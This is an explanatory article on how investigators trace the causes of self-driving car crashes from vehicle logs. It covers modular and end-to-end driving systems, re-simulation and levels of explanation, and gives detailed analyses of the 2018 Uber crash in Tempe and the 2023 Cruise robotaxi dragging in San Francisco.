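# Tracing the causes of self-driving car crashes in modular and end-to-end systems

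## What can investigators read from a self-driving car after a crash?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. The hardware and software that do the whole driving task while engaged make up its automated driving system (ADS). Companies such as Waymo now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, so after a crash there may be no driver to interview. However, the car has usually kept a long record of its sensor data, the results its software computed from them, and the commands sent to the steering and brakes.

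Investigators use the car's record to find which part of the system erred. Explaining why that part erred is a separate task, and it is much harder when the part is a neural network, a kind of program that learns its behavior from examples.

### One pedestrian, step by step

Most self-driving software has been modular, meaning engineers split it into components that pass defined outputs to one another. Suppose a car built this way is traveling at 45 km/h, or 12.5 meters a second, when a woman steps off the curb 50 meters ahead.

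A self-driving car first registers a pedestrian as sensor data. A lidar unit sends out pulses of laser light and times the reflections. Light that comes back after a third of a microsecond has traveled 100 meters, so the object is 50 meters away. Radar does the same with radio waves, and cameras add images. The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS), carried one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. Those figures come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

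The next component, perception, groups the returns into an object and gives it a label. Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist, or "other" if it was unknown. Perception also links each detection to earlier ones to form an object track. If the woman's position shifts 14 centimeters in a tenth of a second, the track gives her a speed of 1.4 meters a second and a heading across the road. A log of this step can hold the time of each detection, the sensor that made it, the label, the position and the speed. The engineering firm Exponent analyzed the root causes of a 2023 San Francisco crash in a report that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Exponent could follow one pedestrian through the data under a single nine-digit track number.

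The prediction module then estimates where the woman will go. Uber's version generated several possible paths for an object from its typical goal (a vehicle in a lane will probably follow the lane) and its tracking history. Suppose the woman is 4 meters from the 2-meter-wide strip of road that the car is about to cover. At her current speed, she will enter the strip after 2.9 seconds and leave it after 4.3 seconds. The car will reach her crossing point after 4.0 seconds, while she is still in the strip. The log now contains a timed prediction of her path, which crosses the car's.

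Planning chooses the car's path and speed. To stop 5 meters short of her, the car must slow by about 1.7 meters per second every second, which passengers would barely notice. A control component turns that plan into a brake command, and the car records the plan, the command and the speed that followed. The timing of each entry matters as much as its content. If the car had started tracking her only when it was 10 meters away, it would have had to slow by 7.8 meters per second every second to stop before reaching her, which is close to the limit of what tires can do on a dry road.

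The interface log records the outputs that one module passes to the next, with their times. An investigator can search it for the module that received a correct input and produced a wrong output. In the Tempe crash, the ADS data included the time of first detection, the successive labels and predicted paths, and the actions the system planned and carried out. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the crash, Uber supplied a summary and, when investigators asked, a playback of the sensor data. In a still from the playback, yellow bands mark the meters ahead of the car, orange lines mark the lane centers, and a purple area marks the car's own path, according to METRO Magazine's caption.

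An interface log records only the summary that one module passes to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that planning modules may work from abstractions that have already discarded information in the sensor stream. If perception never reported the woman, the log shows an empty road, and only the raw sensor data can reveal that she was there.

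### The recorder in an ordinary car

Nearly every new car sold in the United States has an event data recorder, a device that saves a few readings when a crash or an air-bag deployment triggers it. The rule that still covers current models, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), requires the device to keep the car's speed, the throttle or accelerator position, and whether the brake was on for the last 5 seconds before the crash, at two samples a second. The recorder also stores seat-belt status, air-bag timing and the change in speed during the impact. It records steering only if the manufacturer chooses to include it. The agency is extending the period to 20 seconds at ten samples a second, phased in from September 2028.

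More samples from an event data recorder will make it clearer when a driver braked, but they still won't show a pedestrian, because the device records only the car's motion and not the scene around it. The Tempe car had records of both. Volvo's factory-fitted modules held between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, while Uber's data covered all 39 minutes of the drive on public roads. NTSB investigators compared the two where they overlapped and found the vehicle motion consistent, which gave them a check on the data Uber had supplied.

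### Neural networks and end-to-end driving

A neural network is a program made mostly of numbers. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function, so that a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is another adjustable number. The result goes to units in the next layer. The first layer takes in pixel values, and the last produces scores, such as 0.93 for "pedestrian". Programmers don't write the weights. A training procedure sets them by running the network on many examples, measuring the error in its output, and repeatedly shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An engineer can find and understand a programmer's rule such as "brake if the gap falls below 10 meters" in the code, but a weight of 0.017 in the ninth layer has no such meaning on its own. It contributes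 to the score for every image along with millions of other weights, and the effect of changing it depends on their values. An engineer can therefore print every weight and still not find which part of the network deals with cyclists.

Modular systems also contain neural networks. Exponent described Cruise's prediction module as a deep-learning model, meaning a neural network with many layers, inside a system that otherwise kept sensing, perception, prediction and planning separate. In an end-to-end system, by contrast, one network, or several trained jointly, maps sensor input to a driving path or to the controls. Training uses errors in the driving to adjust the weights all the way back to the raw input. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) write in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that networks trained this way on very large amounts of driving respond sensibly to situations such as construction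 zones without being programmed to do so. They count this as a strength, and for driving it probably is one, but it leaves investigators with no line of code to check for that response.

Guan and colleagues call the term "end-to-end" "increasingly overloaded" and note that many such systems keep structured internal representations. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that leave out perception and prediction as steps from those that also learn tasks such as object detection, partly so that people can interpret the system. A human-readable result decoded from inside the network, such as a detected object, is an intermediate output. It looks much like an entry in an interface log, but it is less clear whether it can serve as one, because the car's path may not have depended on it.

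### Replay and re-simulation

A replay either displays what the car recorded or runs the recorded sensor data through the software again. Running the data again can recover information that wasn't saved. If investigators have the same software, weights and input, they can recompute the value of every unit in a network at every instant, so the car doesn't need to store those values, though small differences in timing can prevent an exact match. This is one reason to record exactly which software a car was running, as the NTSB did for the Tempe crash.

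Changing the software or inputs in a re-simulation may change what the car does next. If the car brakes a second earlier than it really did, for example, the images recorded after that moment no longer match the camera's position, and a simulator has to supply new ones. The simulator also has to determine how nearby road users behave. A simple log replay keeps them on the paths they really took, while a reactive simulation lets them respond to the car.

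After the Tempe crash, Volvo re-simulated it to find out what the car's own collision-avoidance functions would have done, because Uber's setup had switched them off whenever the ADS was driving. Volvo tried 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. Automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the rest. The model assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who kept walking in a straight line at constant speed. The result depends heavily on the second assumption, because in the avoided cases the slower car gave her time to walk clear. If she had frozen or turned back, the results could have been different. A re-simulation therefore estimates what would have happened under other conditions, and its value depends on how well the simulator models what was never observed.

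### Four levels of explanation

Fault localization means finding where in a system a failure arose. In robotics, "localization" alone means working out the car's own position, which the Tempe car did mainly by matching lidar data to a detailed map made beforehand. An error in that position is one of the faults investigators might find through fault localization.

The search for a crash's cause can stop at any of four levels: the component, a rule or setting, the mechanism inside a network, or the training that produced that mechanism. In a hypothetical crash that involves all four, a modular car hits a cyclist crossing ahead of it at dusk.

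The cyclist plainly appears in camera frames and lidar returns from 4 seconds before impact, but the interface log has no track for her until 0.8 seconds before. Prediction and planning received data showing an empty lane and behaved properly for an empty lane, so the fault was in the perception component.

Investigators replay the data through the perception system and find that its network detected a possible cyclist, with a score of about 0.4 for three seconds. A line of code discards any detection that scores below 0.5. In a simulation with the threshold at 0.35, the car starts tracking the cyclist three seconds earlier and stops in time. Investigators can now ask whoever chose the threshold why they set it at 0.5. A lower threshold may have made earlier versions brake for shadows. To judge whether 0.5 was a mistake, investigators need to count false alarms and misses over many drives,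 because this crash alone isn't enough evidence.

The setting does not explain why the same cyclist would have scored 0.9 at noon. The cause is in the network, which may rely on the contrast between a rider's legs and the road, and that contrast fades at dusk. To support such a claim, researchers have to experiment, for instance by brightening only the legs in the recorded image and checking whether the score rises, or by altering particular units inside the network. Investigators may have every number from the network and still struggle to work out what the numbers do, whereas at the component level they can be stuck because the car failed to save an output.

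Finally, investigators can examine the network's training. Perhaps the examples included 200,000 cyclists in daylight and 900 at dusk. The evidence for that is in the developer's data store, not in the car, so even a complete record of the drive won't contain it. Engineers could add dusk examples, retrain the network and see whether it now detects the cyclist. If it does, they have a repair but somewhat weaker evidence of the cause, since retraining changes all the weights at once.

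If a hand-written rule was at fault in a crash, investigators can stop tracing the cause once they reach that rule and the people who wrote it.

### Cause, contribution and blame

Crash reports use several terms for "cause", with different meanings. A technical root cause is the engineering failure that investigators hold mainly responsible for an event. A contributing factor is a condition that helped bring the event about or made its outcome worse. In Cruise's filing, Exponent judged it impossible to assign a single root cause to the San Francisco crash as a whole, because of how the robotaxi, the pedestrian, another car and the surroundings interacted. It did name a root cause, along with contributing factors, for the robotaxi's movement after the impact.

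In the dusk example, investigators could reasonably give the "root cause" as the missed detection, the threshold, the reliance on contrast or the thin training data. The term refers to the level where they stopped tracing causes, so it helps to ask which level that was when reading any root-cause report.

The NTSB uses "probable cause" in its own sense. A probable cause may be a person's conduct and need not mention software. In the Tempe crash, it was the failure of the test car's operator, the employee in the driver's seat, to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone had distracted her. The agency listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. A probable cause can therefore be sound and complete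 for the agency's purpose of preventing future accidents without explaining why a network mislabeled a pedestrian.

For any crash in which the software played a part, at which of the four levels do a modular system's records stop? Do the records of an end-to-end system, which may have no interface between perception and planning to log, stop earlier?

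## What did the logs show in the 2018 Uber crash, and where did the explanation stop?

The logs from the Tempe crash led investigators to particular rules in the prediction and braking software. They did not show why the perception software never labeled the victim a pedestrian, although she was in its sensor data for 5.6 seconds. Conditions for the investigation were very favorable, since the system was modular and Uber had supplied what the NTSB called a comprehensive dataset.

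Just before 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound side of Mill Avenue, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. She had set out from the median, so she was walking from the Uber SUV's left to its right and had to cross the left-turn lanes and the left through lane before she reached the SUV's lane. The road was dry, the street lights were on and the speed limit was 45 mph. The automated driving system (ADS) reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so investigators had to compare each module's output with what was on the road.

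### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB's table of the ADS data lists each change in the software's classification of Herzberg or in the path it predicted for her. Between entries, the classification and predicted path stayed the same.

| Seconds before impact | SUV's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the SUV's way |
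| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the SUV's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between static and the left through lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the SUV's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane |
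| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the SUV's lane; fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the SUV's lane; fully in its way |

The radar detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet (107 meters) ahead. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later at roughly 100 meters, close to the manufacturer's stated range of a little over 100 meters. The lidar therefore found her about as early as it could have, and the failure came after detection.

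At 3.9 seconds before impact, the software predicted that Herzberg would travel up the left through lane alongside the SUV. By 1.5 seconds, she had begun to enter the SUV's lane. The software now labeled her "other" and planned to steer around her on the right. That plan could work only if she stood still, but she was walking to the right. After another 0.3 seconds, the steering plan was no longer possible, and the software first registered an emergency.

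The prediction made 1.2 seconds before impact put Herzberg in the SUV's lane, the same path the software would have predicted for a cyclist riding along that lane. If the software was treating her as such a cyclist, it never predicted that she would cross the road, and it detected the danger only because she was already in front of the SUV.

In the table, the SUV slows from 44.8 to 40.5 mph in the last four seconds. At 3.6 seconds before impact, the software had generated a plan to slow down for a right turn at the next intersection on its route. An investigator with only the speed and brake readings of an ordinary event data recorder might have wrongly concluded that the car had started braking for Herzberg.

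The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* (2018) gave somewhat different figures, which some accounts of the crash still use. It put the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact, at 43 mph, and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds, and it gave "unknown object" as the first label. It also described the system as not designed to alert the operator, whereas the final report describes an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The final report supersedes it on all of these points. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the first label as "vehicle" in its table and "other" in its text. The reported first label may depend on whether one starts with the radar or the lidar.

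### Why the predictions failed

Uber's prediction software could use an object's tracking history, the positions where perception had already detected it, only while its label stayed the same. When perception relabeled an object, the software dropped the earlier positions and started again. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, and after most of the label changes in the table, the software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was.

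The software assigned no goal to objects labeled "other", since an unknown thing has no typical direction of travel. It assumed they would stay where they were and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the SUV's path. This works well enough for a trash can but badly for a person the perception system has failed to recognize.

Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could predict that such a person would cross the road only from their observed speed, and only if perception kept detecting them and kept the label "pedestrian". The tracking history therefore mattered most for jaywalkers. Uber knew that jaywalkers were common. Its operator training covered them, several operators told investigators that they met them routinely, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

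The NTSB's measurements allow a rough check of how useful the discarded history would have been. At the crash site the road was 51 feet wide, including a 4-foot bicycle lane and two through lanes of 13.6 feet each, so the left through lane began about 20 feet from the median curb. Herzberg was about 10 feet from that curb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds, so she was moving at about 1.8 meters a second, a brisk walk. At that pace, she would have reached the edge of the SUV's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the log first records her as partly in the SUV's path. A program could therefore have predicted the conflict almost four seconds before impact from two of her positions, without identifying her as a pedestrian.

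But keeping the history might not have been enough alone. The label stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave the software about a second of continuous history. At her walking pace, Herzberg moved nearly 2 meters sideways in that time, yet the software still predicted a bicycle riding up the left through lane. Apparently the goal it assigned to a bicycle in a traffic lane outweighed the sideways movement it had tracked.

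The published rules also don't explain every line of the table. The software had just relabeled Herzberg as a bicycle at both 2.6 and 1.2 seconds before impact, but the first time it predicted that she would stay put, and the second time it assigned her a goal and a path in the SUV's lane. The NTSB noted under the table that path prediction was complex and depended on many factors beyond the details listed. An outside reader can therefore learn which rules mattered but can't recompute each prediction from them. Uber's engineers presumably could, using the code and the recorded data.

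### Why the SUV did not brake hard

The planning software had separate rules for emergencies. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which the deceleration builds up.

When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but received no alert when the second began. If the car could then still avoid the collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake at the limit just to make an impact less severe.

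Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because of false alarms. A developmental system may detect hazards that don't exist, and braking hard for each one endangers the traffic behind the car. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned maneuver could be reasonable for a system at that stage. But it objected to combining this with a rule against emergency braking when a crash was already unavoidable, because together they removed protection that the car could have offered.

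How hard would the SUV have had to brake? The answer below is arithmetic from the speeds in the NTSB's table, not an NTSB finding. Adding up the distance covered between entries gives about 50 meters to the point of impact at 2.6 seconds and about 22 meters at 1.2 seconds. The same method gives 88 meters at 4.5 seconds, which matches a distance that Uber reported for that moment. The constant deceleration that brings a car from speed v to rest in distance d is v²/2d:

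- At 2.6 seconds: 19.9² / (2 × 49.8) ≈ 4.0 m/s²
- At 1.2 seconds: 19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

These figures don't account for the delay before the brakes engage or the limit on jerk. They are also based on a complete stop, although slowing enough for Herzberg to walk clear would have prevented the collision.

To stop in time from 2.6 seconds before impact, the SUV needed little more than half the deceleration that Uber allowed. From 1.2 seconds, it needed more than Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but slightly less than the 9.0 m/s² (0.92 g) that the Tempe police found the SUV could reach on that road. Braking at 9.0 m/s² would have stopped it about a meter and a half short of her, but a tenth of a second of brake delay would have used up that distance. Even a perfect system would therefore probably have hit her, though slowly, if it had started braking only when the software registered an emergency.

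The jerk limit reduced the available braking further. Because deceleration could grow by only 5 m/s² each second, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the impact was 1.2 seconds away. Within both of Uber's limits, the SUV could have stopped with about 8 meters to spare if it had begun braking 2.6 seconds before impact, and it could still have stopped if it had begun about 2.2 seconds before. If it had begun 1.2 seconds before, it would have struck Herzberg at a little over 30 mph instead of 39.

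Removing action suppression, which has drawn much of the attention in this crash, would have changed little on its own. When the one-second suppression began, the SUV could no longer avoid the collision within Uber's braking limits, so the rule against braking only to lessen a crash would have applied at once. The alert would have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact instead of 0.2 seconds. In the actual crash, the SUV traveled almost 19 meters during the suppression and was about 3.5 meters from the pedestrian when the alert sounded. The data on the final moments do not show whether the gradual slowdown began before the operator turned the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

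### What Volvo's system might have done

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking because both companies considered them incompatible with the automated driving system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between competing commands.

In Volvo's simulation, the automatic braking avoided the crash in most variations. Volvo's model registered a pedestrian on a collision path at 50 meters, about 2.6 seconds before impact. The warning would have sounded at 2.5 seconds and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. Uber's ADS had first detected Herzberg three seconds earlier than Volvo's simpler system would have, but the simpler system did better because it braked for an obstacle that the ADS had excluded as a hazard.

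Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the final report that the Volvo system was better able to detect a pedestrian under the circumstances. The simulation can't support that because it assumed ideal sensors. It supports only the conclusion that Volvo's rules for when to brake would have worked given a correct detection. Even that conclusion calls for some caution, because Volvo's pedestrian function could avoid or soften collisions at speeds up to 43 mph, and the SUV was traveling slightly faster than that when the simulated brakes came on.

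Physical tests fill part of this gap. Thatcham Research, a British organization, drove the same model and year of Volvo at the crash speed toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing program, had found that a different Volvo with the same generation of equipment could avoid a crossing adult at up to 37 mph. None of these tests fully reproduced the conditions that night, but their results agree with the simulation.

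### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, having changed most of the rules that had come to light in the logs. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and it could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. Uber had phased out action suppression, and the car now braked in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the force of the impact. The limit on jerk rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's warning and braking functions stayed on during automated driving, after Uber moved its radars to another frequency and the two companies worked out which system's brake command would take priority.

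The higher jerk limit may have been one of the more important changes. By the same arithmetic, braking that began at 1.2 seconds and rose at the new rate to 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 22 mph, compared with a little over 30 mph at the old rate, and pedestrians are much more likely to survive at the lower speed.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms or unnecessary hard braking after it dropped action suppression. This is weak evidence about the trade-off that had worried Uber, because it was now testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, while its cars in Tempe had driven at up to 45 mph. Slower cars have more time to resolve an uncertain detection, and the loop may have contained fewer things that could confuse the software.

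Uber also ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to Uber, that version labeled Herzberg a pedestrian at about 88 meters, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path. It would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Firm but ordinary braking, at a constant deceleration of about 2.6 m/s² starting 4 seconds before the impact, would have stopped the car in time.

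The part of this result about the label deserves more trust than most re-simulations because the run replayed real data until the brakes came on. The result still came from Uber, though, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the new version included changes besides those it describes. The run therefore shows that all the changes together would have worked, but not how much each contributed, which is hard to determine when several fixes could each have prevented the crash.

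### The operator and the company

Investigators could trace the human causes of the crash much further back. The operator told them she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the ADS's status. But the tablet's data showed no interaction or alerts at the time, and records from a video service showed a television program streaming to her phone throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed that she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before it.

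The NTSB then calculated how long an attentive driver would have had to react. The SUV came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in plain view, and the agency found that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. That estimate looks cautious. The agency seems to have subtracted the car's roughly 2-second stopping time from the 3.9 seconds, but a braking car covers less ground than one traveling at full speed. Braking at 0.92 g from 44 mph, the SUV would have stopped in about 21 meters, a distance it covered in little more than a second at full speed. An attentive driver probably had over two and a half seconds to start braking.

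The investigation then moved from the operator to the people who supervised her. Uber had installed cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and people who monitor a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it closely, an effect known as automation complacency. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not done enough to counter it.

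The operator's failure to monitor the road remained the probable cause. On its case page, the NTSB lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. The final report also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, added cameras that sound a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and created a separate safety department.

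Investigators could use policies, personnel files and interviews to examine why the safety driver acted as she did and why nobody stopped her. For the perception software, they had only a list of the labels it assigned, which did not show why it assigned them.

### The label that nobody explained

The NTSB seems to explain why Herzberg was never labeled a pedestrian. Its final report states that the system never classified her as one, or correctly predicted her path, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. Fortune (2019) quoted the line about jaywalkers when the agency released its investigation files. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported that the car failed to stop because Uber had not programmed it to react to jaywalkers. It also mistakenly listed "pedestrian" among the labels that alternated. A news summary titled *Blind Spot*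 went further and described closeness to a crosswalk as a feature the model used to classify pedestrians. If that were right, the investigation would have traced the cause to the inside of the classifier, the part of perception that assigns the labels.

The NTSB's description of the software indicates that it could label people away from a crosswalk as pedestrians. Crosswalks appear in the rules for goals, which prediction applied after perception had chosen a label. One rule gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, which makes sense only if the software could label people there as pedestrians. The agency also states that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not give them a goal of jaywalking, and it lists the wrong label, the lost history and the missing goal as three separate reasons for the failed prediction.

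The most likely explanation is that the sentence is loosely written. It gives the missing crosswalk as the reason for both the wrong label and the wrong path. The missing crosswalk explains only part of the wrong path, because the software never treated Herzberg as a pedestrian and so never applied the pedestrian rule to her. An earlier version of the sentence, in the *Vehicle Automation Report*, describes a failure to predict "her goal as a jaywalking pedestrian or a cyclist" and links the missing crosswalk to that failure.

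Neither NTSB document describes the classifier receiving map information about crosswalks, so the claim that it relied on such information has no published support. This does not prove that the classifier ignored crosswalks. Engineers could reasonably have given it their locations, because a person in the road is more likely to be near a crosswalk than far from one.

Elsewhere in its analysis, the NTSB gives a different reason for the wrong label, that identifying objects is challenging for any ADS. This is true, but it applies equally to any mislabeled object.

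Poor sensor data may explain why the software failed to recognize Herzberg early on, but it can't fully explain the failure. A person 100 meters away reflects few lidar pulses, and she became visible in the recording from the ADS's forward camera only about 2 seconds before impact. Perception combined lidar, radar and camera data, but the table lists lidar as the source of every label after the first. At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was only about 28 meters away, yet the label still changed from "bicycle" back to "other". Uber's later software also recognized her at 88 meters from the same recording, so the data contained the information needed to recognize her, but the software in the car that night failed to use it.

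The bicycle may also explain some of the labels. A person walking beside a bicycle, seen from the side, has a shape that mixes two of the software's categories, and the software had no category for the combination. "Bicycle" was partly right. This would fit the last few labels better than the earlier ones, and it doesn't explain why the software classified her as a vehicle.

The two documents also do not establish what kind of program did the labeling. The final report mentions machine learning once, in a general remark that developing such systems involves errors and failures. The NTSB did not report that a trained neural network produced the changing labels, though later engineers who discuss the crash may well picture one. The kind of program matters because an investigator could have read hand-written rules line by line but would have had to experiment on a network.

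Some experiments would have been simple to set up with either kind of program. Uber had the recorded data, and the NTSB had identified the software version, 2018.071.3p1. Engineers could have run that version on the recording with a crosswalk added to the map where Herzberg was crossing. If the label had changed to "pedestrian", the crosswalk explanation would have been right. Engineers could also have removed the lidar points from the bicycle and checked whether the remaining shape received the correct label. Neither NTSB document mentions such a test.

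The agency had a defensible reason for not pursuing the cause of the wrong labels. It held that a developmental system will mislabel things, so its developer must provide other layers of protection, such as automatic braking that does not depend on the ADS and an operator who is watching the road. Several of its findings follow from that view and would hold whatever had caused the errors. A better explanation would still have been useful, because readers cannot tell from the published record whether the same software would have recognized Herzberg if she had been walking without the bicycle, or whether it would have made the same mistake with a person pushing a stroller.

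## What did the logs show when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023?

The logs showed that the robotaxi dragged the woman because its software had located her incorrectly. The car hit her with its front bumper, but the software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed put. Investigators followed this error through the object track, the collision rules and a mistake in the car's map. As in the Tempe crash, the published account traces the error only as far as the perception software. It does not explain why that software lost a woman it had tracked for more than half a minute.

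At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, the robotaxi was waiting at a red light at Market Street in San Francisco with nobody on board. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars started across the intersection. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

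Cruise hired Exponent to find the technical root cause. Exponent's report is the appendix to a longer report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel about Cruise's failure to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. Exponent depended on data and staff that Cruise supplied. Its investigators read the software documentation, interviewed engineers, inspected the car, and spent several days at Cruise going through the recording frame by frame. They used Webviz, a Cruise program that displays the sensor data together with the outputs of perception, prediction and planning. They timed events relative to the moment the robotaxi first touched the woman, listed those that affected the outcome, and looked for the causes of each.

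### The timeline

Exponent's times are scattered through its report. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, merged them into one sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The table draws on both accounts, and Koopman read its two earliest speeds from a graph.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | Lidar detects the pedestrian. The software labels her correctly and starts a track |
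| −7.9 | She enters the far crosswalk. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the robotaxi's lane |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi is moving at about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi is moving at 17.6 mph |
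| −2.0 | Continuous tracking of her ends |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.55 meters) ahead of it |
| −0.41 | The software predicts an imminent collision |
| −0.3 | The software labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The software sends steering and braking commands, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph. The software registers a side collision |
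| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | The robotaxi starts moving again |
| 3.8 | The traction control system reacts to a slipping wheel |
| 5.8 | The software registers a malfunction, which makes the car stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest |

The perception system tracked the woman continuously as she walked along the sidewalk, waited at the corner and crossed the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan then hit her and carried her on its hood and then its roof as it swerved left over the center line and back to the right. Within a second of the impact, the software began to classify and track her only intermittently, and it never regained a steady track.

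According to notes a Cruise employee took more than a week later, a remote assistance worker had seen the woman flung onto the robotaxi's hood. Koopman accepted this account, but Exponent concluded from video that she landed on the Nissan's hood and was face down on the road before the robotaxi reached her. The timing supports Exponent's account. The robotaxi's front wheel ran over her 0.23 seconds after its bumper touched her, and the car traveled less than 2 meters in that time, so she could hardly have landed on the hood and fallen off. The worker may have confused the two cars in a short video clip.

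The robotaxi first sent the remote assistance center in Arizona a video clip of about 3 seconds and then one of 14 seconds, but both ended before the car moved again, so they did not show the dragging. Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out from the data at the center that the car might have traveled one or two car lengths with the woman underneath, and he told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. A 45-second video from nine cameras showed the dragging in one pane. It had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify anyone until it had finished processing the rest of the car's data, more than four hours later.

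### From a wrong position to a wrong maneuver

Cruise's software had a separate collision detection system that registered contact with the outside of the car, estimated its severity and chose the car's response. To determine which part of the car had been hit, the system used the positions that perception had assigned to nearby objects immediately before the impact.

By then the woman was lying just in front of the bumper, where the lidar sensors could detect only one of her legs, because it was bent up and out toward the next lane. The resulting track did not match her real position, so the collision detection system placed the impact on the side of the car.

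A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side collision, the software used a milder response called an outermost lane stop, in which the car moves out of traffic to the edge of the road. This maneuver is meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash.

Even this maneuver should not have moved the car, because it had already stopped in the outermost lane, beside a bicycle lane. But the edge of that lane was mislabeled in the semantic map, a stored map that labels the parts of the road, so the software rejected the position as a stopping place. After standing still for a twentieth of a second, the car set off again and reached 7.7 mph.

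The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them. The dragging ended because her body affected how the wheels turned. One wheel slipped, and over the next few seconds the left rear wheel's rotation diverged from that of the others. The software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. Without the mismatch, according to Quinn Emanuel's report, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place to pull over.

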